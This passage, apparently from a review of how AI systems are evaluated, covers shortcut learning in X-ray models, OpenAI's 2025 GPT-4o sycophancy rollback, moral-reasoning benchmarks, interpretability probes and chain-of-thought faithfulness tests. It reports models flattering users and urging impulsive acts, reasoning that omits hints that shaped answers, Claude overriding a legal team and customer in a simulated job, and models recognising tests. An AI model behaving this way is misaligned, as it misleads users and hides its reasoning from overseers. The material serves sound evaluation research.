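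DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the left–right markers between a COVID image and another image. The predicted odds of COVID rose for the image that received the COVID image's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This experiment shows that the models used the markers, whereas a drop in performance at a new hospital could have other causes.

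They also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. Their networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If these are associated with COVID at both the original and the new hospitals, a model can use them and still pass. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital but miss patients who have not yet been treated.

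Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* that even state-of-the-art models remain vulnerable to shortcuts. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text. The final classifiers ranked images well, but their probabilities did not match how often patients had the condition. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds that test scores on questions about medical images overstate how well models use the images, because the wording can give away the answer.

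In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) recovered information about an image's source from the internal representations of small models. This is weak evidence that the models use the source as a shortcut, because the dataset's folder structure stood in for hospitals, and a model may encode information that doesn't affect its diagnoses. Removing the information made the models less useful.

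Performance doesn't always fall sharply when a model is used at a new hospital. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies from 2022 to 2025 on other kinds of scan, and several of the studies found only small drops at new sites. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a model that reads chest CT scans and from 0.95 to 0.91 for one that detects prostate cancer. Six studies are too few to establish what is typical, and a small drop doesn't rule out shortcuts, because some still work at a new hospital.

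### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI intended the model to give correct, helpful responses in line with its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, but the model seems to have learned to give responses that users would like at that moment.

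Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the favourable user results. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy.

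OpenAI found the problem by monitoring early use and feedback over the following weekend. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short release reached many people.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training rewards a response for quality and for approval, with weights 1 − w and w. Let an honest response score 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one 0.5 and 0.9. Then

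reward for honesty = 0.8 − 0.3w

reward for flattery = 0.5 + 0.4w

Flattery earns more than honesty once w is above 3/7, or about 43%. If w starts at 25% and two changes each add 10 percentage points, honesty still earns more after either change alone, but flattery earns more after both. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

The A/B test was a poor check on this problem because it used thumbs ratings and user preferences, which are much like the signal used in the new reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will score higher on both the test and the reward. The expert testers used different criteria, which may be why they noticed the problem.

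OpenAI's account is useful because the company knew what had changed in training, but it has a clear interest in how people see the episode. OpenAI published no test scores and no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

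### Wrong target, shortcut or wrong feedback

Only the X-ray models clearly failed to generalise. The health-care algorithm predicted costs well for new patients, and the manufacturer found the same bias in its national data. The algorithm's developers had given it the wrong target, a problem that *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls "label bias". Data from more patients at more hospitals would have made it better at predicting cost.

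GPT-4o's failure is harder to classify because OpenAI has published nothing that would distinguish between two explanations. Users may have rewarded flattery during training, in which case the model generalised correctly from bad feedback when it flattered people in new conversations. Or they may have rewarded only ordinary warmth, which the model extended to encouraging anger, and that would be partly a failure of generalisation.

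Wrong feedback resembles a wrong target, but the model has more influence over the feedback. While a hospital's past costs stay the same whatever an algorithm predicts, a chatbot's ratings depend on what it has just written, so training can produce new ways of pleasing people that nobody had thought to look for.

| | Wrong target | Shortcut | Wrong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Cost in place of need | Hospital in place of disease | Approval in place of good advice |
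| Score on the training objective in new conditions | Stays high | Falls when the association changes | Can stay high |
| Evidence that can reveal it | The outcome that matters, compared across groups | New sites, or edits to the suspected feature | A measure that does not depend on user approval |
| Remedy | New labels | Data in which the feature and the answer come apart | A different reward, or different weights |

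The causes can also occur together. In Zech and colleagues' study, Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites. This may explain some of the difference in pneumonia rates that made the hospital such a useful shortcut.

### Values in real conversations

OpenAI had no routine test for sycophancy. Examining what a model does in ordinary use can reveal behaviour that nobody has written a test for. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic with a random sample of 700,000 user conversations with Claude models from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 conversations in which the response required judgement rather than mainly facts.

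A Claude model then read each conversation and listed the values that the response expressed, in short labels such as "healthy boundaries". Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that appears to influence a response, whether or not the model states it. They counted users' values only when users stated them explicitly. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations in the sample, and the researchers discarded labels that came from only one or a few conversations. In a validation exercise, human reviewers agreed that the labels accurately represented a conversation 98.8% of the time.

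The method found 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about 0.01% of conversations, helped the researchers find possible cases of users bypassing the model's safeguards.

To find which values go with which tasks, Huang and colleagues compared the observed number of cases O with the number E expected if the two were unrelated:

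r = (O − E) / √(E·(1 − p)·(1 − q))

Here p is the share of all conversations that express the value, and q is the share that involve the task. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 conversations express healthy boundaries and 1% are about relationships. We would expect 20 conversations to combine the two by chance. If 60 do, r is about 9.1, well above the researchers' threshold of 4.33. In a sample ten times as large, the same threefold excess would give an r of about 29. A high r is therefore good evidence that an association exists, but it does not measure its strength. In the real data, healthy boundaries were strongly associated with relationship advice, and historical accuracy with questions about controversial events.

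The study also found that Claude supported users' values in 42.7% of conversations, offered a different perspective in 6.6% and resisted in 5.4%. When it supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues say this mirroring could be appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy. The labels don't distinguish between the two, because a model that praises only good business plans and one that praises every plan may both express "encouragement" in the same conversation.

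The method also needs conversations with real users, so it can't replace testing before release. The sample covers one week and one company's models. A Claude model judged Claude's responses, and it may share the blind spots of the models that wrote them or be inclined to see helpfulness in them. The reviewers' agreement shows that the labels were reasonable, but not that the labelled values caused the responses.

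Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If mirroring increased after an update, the new model might be more sycophantic, or users might have started bringing it different problems. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions during the same week would separate these explanations, and the comparison could use the value labels instead of users' approval.

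## Testing moral judgement: surveys, verdicts and reasons

Real conversations contain only the moral questions that users raise, so to compare models, researchers have to choose the questions, put the same ones to every model and decide how to score the answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. The table shows what the studies examined, and a study can appear in several rows.

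| What the study examined | Studies, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Verdicts, such as whether an act is wrong | 68 |
| Whether verdicts match a reference answer | 52 |
| Reasons for the verdicts | 33 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
| Weighing of the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
| Whether verdicts are reasonable, even if they match no reference answer | 10 |
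| Whether the model notices that it needs more information | 3 |

Nearly every study in the review scored verdicts, and fewer than half looked at the reasons behind them. The reviewers stopped searching in July 2025, so the counts leave out several of the tests described below.

### Surveys and forced choices

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics since 1981. Researchers can put its questions to a language model and compare the answers with each country's. If 70% of people in one country and 30% in another agree with a statement, and a model agrees in 65% of its runs, its answers are closer to the first country's. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the moral value problem. The task is to predict

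P(j | q, π)

which is the distribution of judgements j that a population π would give to a question q. A model that does this well reproduces what a population says. Its score leaves open whether the population is right and whether the model would act on the same values.

Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, used the survey to interpret a different kind of test. In 2021 they had an early version of GPT-3 summarise texts from several cultures, and some of the values changed in the summaries. GPT-3 presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for immigration control. Its summaries of UN and UNESCO documents kept more of the original values, perhaps because many countries had to agree on the documents' wording. More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in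 English, which fits the American slant. But the researchers chose the texts and interpreted the summaries themselves, and that version of the model no longer exists.

Forced choices between pairs of outcomes can show whether a model's preferences are coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models make many such choices, then looked for "utilities", one number per outcome, such that the model prefers the outcome with the higher number. No such numbers exist for a model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, so the rate of these cycles measures incoherence. The three choices among x, y and z can be answered in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. They found that larger models made more coherent choices.

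*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) treats cycles in a model's preferences as unambiguous evidence of an incoherent policy. The absence of cycles is much weaker evidence that the model has values. A model that always picked the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle, even though its utilities would only reflect word counts.

The usual objection to surveys and forced choices is that models answer inconsistently. Kierans and colleagues cite a study that gave models one questionnaire about abstract moral principles and another about concrete violations. The models were consistent within each questionnaire, but their answers to the two conflicted. This need not be a mistake, since a person can value loyalty and still think it right to report a friend's crime, but it means that a model's stated principles don't reliably predict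 its judgements of particular cases. The relabelling effect that Oh and Demberg found is harder to justify, because nobody's values depend on an option's label. In Huang's tests, models gave steadier answers on numerical scales, so the objection applies most strongly to a single forced choice in a single format.

### Verdicts as a test to pass

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a large collection of short scenarios with moral labels from crowdworkers. They tried to remove examples that a model could answer from word choice alone, but this wasn't enough. Kilov and colleagues describe work from 2022 in which language models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. The 2022 researchers could also reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

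In 2021, Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a model trained on five sets of moral judgements to give moral verdicts on situations that users described in their own words. Oh and Demberg report that a later analysis found Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views, ranking autonomy above community and divinity.

Talat and colleagues objected to treating ethics as a test that a model can pass. Crowdworkers' labels record what those workers thought, and the most common opinion in a dataset can still be wrong. A fixed set of labels also captures only one group's views at one time, even though people revise their moral views by arguing about them.

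The objection is strongest where reasonable people disagree, because scoring against one label favours models that don't reflect the disagreement. Value pluralism holds that several values can be legitimate even when they conflict. Suppose 60% of annotators call an act acceptable and 40% call it wrong, and the test keeps only the majority label. A model that always answers "acceptable" scores 100%, while a model that gives the two answers in the same proportions as the annotators scores 60% on average, even though it represents them better.

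Verdict tests are still useful for finding responses that almost any moral view would count as failures, though passing them is weak evidence of anything deeper. For example, hardly anyone thinks it right to leave the victim of a hit-and-run by the road, so a model that recommends doing so has clearly failed.

### Five parts of a moral judgement

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares predicting people's moral verdicts with predicting their answers to mathematics questions. A model that predicted those answers perfectly would repeat common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller. The paper therefore divides moral judgement into five parts and scores each one. In the table's invented example, a caretaker finds a tenant sleeping in the boiler room in winter.

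| Part | What a good answer might include |
|---|---|
| Spotting the relevant features | The fumes, the cold outside and the rule against sleeping there, but not the colour of the door |
| Weighing them | The fumes matter more than the rule |
| Giving reasons | Fumes matter because they could kill the tenant |
| Reaching a judgement | Get the tenant out now and deal with the rule later |
| Noticing missing information | Does the tenant have anywhere else to sleep? |

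In the first experiment, six models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 short cases from earlier studies. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 assessors compared answers in pairs and said which was better on each of the five parts. From these choices, the researchers gave every system a score. If system A has score a and system B has score b, then

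probability that A's answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The human score is fixed at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for spotting relevant features, so its answer should beat the human one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 cases from an unpublished database. The cases mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, and GPT-4o had removed morally loaded language from them. The table shows the scores for spotting relevant features as expected win rates against the human answer. A dash means no significant difference.

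| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

In the new cases, no model differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a judgement, and Gemini was better at noticing missing information. The models were weak mainly at deciding what mattered.

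Kilov and colleagues attribute this to how people write moral test cases. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, uses verbs like "steal" and "lie" that already contain a judgement, and ends with an explicit dilemma. A reader can also assume that whatever the text mentions is there for a reason. The writer has therefore done much of the work of spotting relevant features before the model sees the case.

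This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways too. The published cases may have been in the models' training data. The second experiment used new human answers, and most of its assessors were British, whereas most in the first were North American. A cleaner test would present the same case with and without the clutter and loaded verbs. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the assessors didn't rate professional philosophers' answers to the new cases above the public's on any of the five parts. Either philosophical training doesn't help with such cases, or untrained assessors can't see where it helps.

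### MoReBench

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists instead of comparing answers. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, and a philosopher wrote a list of criteria for a good analysis of each one. The 500 public cases have 10 to 30 criteria each, and 11,450 in total. The criteria cover whether the analysis identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, helps the person decide and avoids harmful advice.

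Suppose a tenant asks whether to report an elderly neighbour who keeps a dog against the rules, when a child in the building is allergic to dogs. A rubric with invented weights might give 3 points for mentioning the allergy, 2 for mentioning what the dog means to the neighbour and 2 for suggesting a conversation with her first, and subtract 3 for advising the tenant to threaten her. In a simple version of the scoring, an analysis that meets the first two criteria but doesn't suggest a conversation or advise a threat gets 5 of 7 points, or 71%. In MoReBench, another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answers yes or no for each criterion.

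Zhu and Lazar scored 13 models on the public cases, with results from 63.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 75.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Size made little difference. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 72.4, and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2. Perhaps this sort of analysis needs little capability, or the rubrics don't measure whatever larger models do better.

Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in a blog post also called *MoReBench*, say the benchmark's purpose is to find out whether a model's decisions reflect coherent moral reasoning or surface-level compliance. A checklist is not well suited to that because, as Kierans and colleagues point out, a model can mention a consideration without using it, or use it without mentioning it. MoReBench also adjusts scores for length so that answers don't gain from length alone. Kierans and colleagues argue that this rewards short answers that meet the criteria without showing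 any reasoning.

### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). Competence would matter in allocating organ transplants, for example, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works. Nobody can test every case in advance, so a hospital would need some reason to expect a model to make good decisions in new ones.

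Haas and colleagues see three obstacles to testing for competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that models have been trained on the standard moral dilemmas and the commentary on them, so they may be able to imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments. A sign of this is that models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short free response.

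Another obstacle is that many considerations interact. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but most people make an exception for a surprise party. A competent model has to take the party into account while ignoring irrelevant details such as the day of the week.

The last obstacle is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and areas of life, and better-worded questions won't remove those differences. The paper suggests that a global effort to develop culturally specific evaluations may be necessary.

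Haas and colleagues call for adversarial and confirmatory tests to deal with imitation. An adversarial test uses unfamiliar cases that a model should get wrong if it is only imitating. A confirmatory test looks for the pattern of answers expected from a model that responds to the right considerations.

### A worked test

UAB Reporter mentions an example from the paper that involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. This could happen if a man can't have children and his own father donates the sperm, making the man the child's legal father and its genetic half-brother. A summary of the case sounds like incest, but the donor and the child's mother are not related, and nobody has had sex with a relative.

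A model might condemn the arrangement because it resembles incest, accept it because the model accepts fertility treatment generally, or base its verdict on whether everyone has freely agreed. Independently changing who the donor is and whether the mother consents gives four versions of the case, and the table shows the verdict each rule would give.

| Version | Condemn what resembles incest | Accept fertility treatment | Require free consent |
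|---|---|---|---|
| Man's father donates, all agree freely | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Stranger donates, all agree freely | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Man's father donates, mother agrees under pressure | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |
| Stranger donates, mother agrees under pressure | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |

The first version is the adversarial one because it detects a model that judges cases by their resemblance to incest, but it can't separate the other two rules. The last version can, and it serves as the confirmatory part. The donor is a stranger and nothing resembles incest, but the verdict should still change when consent is no longer free. A model that answered at random would produce the whole pattern in the last column once in 16 attempts on average, so an evaluator needs several sets of cases.

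Each version should also appear in different wordings, in both multiple-choice and free-response form, and with irrelevant details such as the day of the week changed. The text should describe the pressure without labelling it, for example by writing that the husband reminds his wife whose name is on the house. If it says that he "threatens" her, a model could get the right pattern by reacting to that word, which is the kind of highlighting Kilov and colleagues warn about.

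Moral pluralism limits what the test can show. Some religious traditions reject all sperm donation, and a model that followed such a tradition would call all four versions wrong, so the test would not show how the model treats consent. An evaluator could state a particular tradition's rules in the prompt and test whether the model applies them, or choose a case in which consent is also decisive under that tradition.

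### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar think MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. An open answer usually follows one line of argument and leaves out some considerations, even if the writer knows them. The philosophers who wrote the rubrics had a different task, listing what a good analysis should contain. Zhu and Lazar gave models that same task on 100 of the cases and had the MoReBench judge check how much of the human rubric each model's list covered.

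| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's list | Score of its open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The change of task removes most of the gap, so an omission from an open answer is poor evidence that a model doesn't know about a consideration. But Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, covers more of the human rubric than Gemini 2.5 Pro does, which casts doubt on the measure. Small models may know nearly as much as large ones about what matters in these dilemmas, or the judge may accept loose matches, in which case almost any sensible list would score above 80%. Comparing each human rubric with a model's list for an unrelated dilemma would show how lenient the judge is.

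Zhu and Lazar also looked for considerations that appeared on only one side. Over 100 cases and 11 models, they counted 5,748 in the models' lists alone and 2,542 in the human lists alone (a ratio of 2.26), although they had chosen cases that seemed likely to favour the human lists. Most of the difference comes from criteria about practical wisdom and framing (2,559 against 542) or epistemic humility (829 against 285), such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. The models' lists add only slightly more criteria labelled as consequences, duties or roles than the human lists do (1,448 against 1,330). Zhu and Lazar accept that people may dispute whether advice on how to reason counts as a moral consideration.

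Their other argument is about the human rubrics. MoReBench's instructions required criteria that most good responses would meet and that were not tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 5,043 criteria (44%). With the new wording, the average score of the 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

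Some of the original criteria were clearly demanding. One combined two conditions by requiring an option to be "suitable and humane". Even when a human-written criterion and a model-written one made almost the same point, the same answers met the human version less often (89.1% against 93.1%). But making a criterion more general also makes it easier to meet, whether or not it was unfair before, so we can't tell from the rise in scores how much of the original difficulty was a flaw and how much was a legitimate demand for precision. Philosophers who hadn't seen the scores could help settle this by judging a sample of the old and new wordings.

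Language models did most of the work at every stage: they wrote the lists, matched the criteria, found fault with the human wording, replaced it and scored the results. There is no obvious sign that they favoured themselves, since GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points from the rewriting and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.3, both near the average, but this comparison would not reveal a preference that all the models share. The study also has no open answers from people, so nobody knows how a philosopher would score on the original rubrics. Zhu and Lazar make this point, which weakens the pessimistic reading of MoReBench as much as the optimistic one.

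### Listing considerations and weighing them

Suppose two chatbots answer the tenant who asked about the neighbour's dog. Both mention the allergy, the rule, the neighbour's loneliness and the chance to talk to her first. One advises reporting the dog because rules should be followed, while the other advises it only if the allergy is serious. Both would score the same on a checklist of considerations, although they would treat the next case differently.

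Zhu and Lazar say their results are evidence that models can weigh considerations, because open answers meet nearly all the criteria after the rewriting, including those about the reasoning process. They concede that rubrics can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the argument before it. Other evidence suggests that a model can list considerations without weighing them well. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2% of the human rubric, but its choices on easy moral questions shifted more than any other model's when Shaw and colleagues put an unrelated story before the questions.

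The results also don't contradict the study by Kilov and colleagues, which Lazar co-authored. MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully prepared texts in which most of the details matter, so a model that lists the considerations well there may still miss them in a long email thread about something else.

Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, also distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from behavioural competence, which is being disposed to act on them. A person can have either without the other. He thinks current models are closer to moral competence than most people believe, and probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. But he says his group has worked mostly on analytical competence, while alignment depends much more on behavioural competence. His optimism about models' moral reasoning is therefore compatible with serious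 doubts about whether they would act on it.

### Values and norms

Kierans and colleagues argue that most tests miss how a model gets from a value to a verdict. Caring about harm doesn't determine what to do about it. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected. A Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, even if that would reduce the total harm. A virtue ethicist considers what a compassionate person would do. A questionnaire that shows only that a model cares about harm can't show which of these approaches the model follows.

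They call the missing part the moral norm problem. Given a question q and a moral theory T, the model must produce a judgement j and a justification r that derives j from T's principles and the relevant features of the case. Success at this is independent of predicting opinion, since a model may match a population's answers without being able to justify any of them, or apply a theory correctly and reach a conclusion that most of the population rejects. In their view, a values questionnaire therefore lacks construct validity as a measure of moral reasoning.

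Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, scored one version of this step. In their framework, a model first turns an abstract value such as loyalty into a precept for the situation, and then checks the likely consequences of each action against that precept. They tested only open models. Results varied a lot, and abductive reasoning was a persistent weakness. (Abduction is reasoning to the explanation or interpretation that best fits the case.)

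A norm test lets an evaluator mark a derivation without deciding which theory is true. But philosophers also disagree about what each theory implies, and Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that no shared dataset of principles and correct applications exists. A model that applies Kant's principles on request may not use them when nobody mentions Kant. The test therefore measures whether a model can follow a norm, which is useful if developers intend to give it one.

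### Consistency without an answer key

Libert and colleagues try to avoid reference answers. They argue that if a model has any coherent policy, its behaviour should meet four conditions. In the table, p is the share of runs in which the model takes a given action, and c is the share of correct choices in cases with a clear answer. The formulas leave out the corrections for sampling noise.

| Condition | What it requires | Score |
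|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability (S) | Rewording a case doesn't change the verdict | 1 minus the spread between wordings, relative to the largest possible spread |
| Monotonicity (M) | As the stakes rise, the verdict moves one way or stays put | Net change in p divided by total change |
| Decisiveness (D) | The model gives the same verdict on most runs | 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p) |
| Pareto viability (P) | The model chooses an option that everyone prefers and the authorities permit | 2c − 1 |

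Suppose p is 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 as the stakes rise through five levels. The net change is 0.6 and the total change is 1.0, so M is 0.6. The overall score is the fourth root of S·M·D·P, where a negative P counts as zero.

They tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In the first, the agent detects a chemical leak and must choose between stopping it and waiting for the legal review its instructions require. In the second, a customer of a financial firm wants a direct answer about data policies, but the agent has been told to send a link. In the third, the agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. Each case had five wordings and five levels of stakes, and each model completed 10,500 trials. The last column gives the largest difference in p between two wordings of the same case.

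| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Largest effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
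| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

In one case, one wording almost always led Claude to the action and another almost never did. Gemini scored 0.99 on one task and 0.21 on another, so a good score on one task did not predict a good score on the others.

The models did better on monotonicity, with only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and job scoring below 0.9. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it was cheap and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. This is behavioural evidence that Claude weighs considerations, which a list of them can't provide. The models often respond both to relevant considerations and to irrelevant wording.

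A high overall score can hide a serious fault. In the data-policy job, Claude always disclosed the details and scored 0.43 on Pareto viability, which means it chose wrongly in more than a quarter of the clear cases. In some of these, it insisted on disclosure even after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. Because its scores on the other three conditions were near 1, the geometric mean of all four was still about 0.81, the best result of any model in that job.

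The conditions also don't test whether a policy is good. They do rule out a model that always gives the same answer, since it would get half the clear cases wrong, making P and the overall score 0. But a model that was consistently harsher on tenants who write informally could meet all four conditions if the clear cases didn't involve style. Libert and colleagues present the conditions as a minimum requirement for alignment, to be used alongside tests of content. They also warn against training on the score, since this could push models towards rigid rules.

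Two explanations fit the instability. A model may have a stable policy that the wording of the prompt partly obscures, or it may have no policy and only react to the wording. In the first case, developers could train the model to ignore irrelevant changes to the prompt. In the second, Libert and colleagues think that training on outputs would not be enough, and that safety would have to come from restrictions on where and how people use the model.

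## Measurements inside the model, and models that recognise tests

More answers of the same kind may not reveal whether a model has a stable policy or only reacts to wording, because that depends on what produces the answers. A model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n independent tests without a failure, which drops below 5% once p is above about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, an evaluator can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for cases like those 300. A model that mishandles only complaints from one street will pass every test that leaves out that street. The calculation also assumes that the model would behave the same way outside the test, which may be false if it can recognise tests.

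Researchers therefore also examine the network's internal activity, the reasoning that many models write before answering, and the training data.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A common way to look inside a network is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some property from the internal activity. Suppose the housing office's model turns each complaint into two internal numbers, d for danger and s for formality, and then computes

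urgency = 1·d + 0·s

A probe could read the formality of every complaint from s, but the model doesn't use that information. To find this out, a researcher has to change s and see whether the urgency changes.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly examined an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses. They mapped the pixels that contributed most to its answers, and the map highlighted a source tag in the corner of many horse pictures. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the model classified the car as a horse.

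*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) applies the same kind of test to language models. The researchers measured how a small change in the activity h at one layer changes the activity at the last layer, and averaged this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. J·h favours the words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

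Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, so it was using the pattern and not just producing it as a by-product.

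It is harder to show that a model doesn't use some information. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have been getting information about the language from other internal activity. If altering a pattern has no effect on a task, this therefore shows only that the model doesn't rely on that pattern for that task.

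The patterns the J-lens finds also account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity, and the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not involve these patterns at all. An evaluator who finds nothing suspicious with the lens therefore cannot rule out harmful behaviour.

### What would count as finding a value

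One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes close to locating a value. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles, but not on how to act in the task. Afterwards it behaved dishonestly less often in tests, and patterns for words like "honest" and "integrity" appeared while it worked. Removing the new patterns largely reversed the improvement, which is good evidence that they contributed to it.

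This still doesn't establish that the model follows a rule of honesty. The patterns might affect its behaviour only in situations like those in its training, or make it avoid conduct that looks dishonest. Researchers have no accepted standard for how many situations and alterations they must try before claiming to have found a value.

A pattern that looks like a value may also have little effect on what the model does. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, as if the model were about to object, yet in 88% of cases it argued for the rejected option.

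### Written reasoning

Many current models write a "chain of thought" before they answer. If this text included everything that influenced the answer, an evaluator could read it to find out which rule the model had followed. Researchers test whether it does by giving the model a multiple-choice question with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

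Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

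The scoring method also makes a large difference. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords such as "professor", then passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table shows the share of changed answers in which each method found an acknowledgement.

| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
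| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
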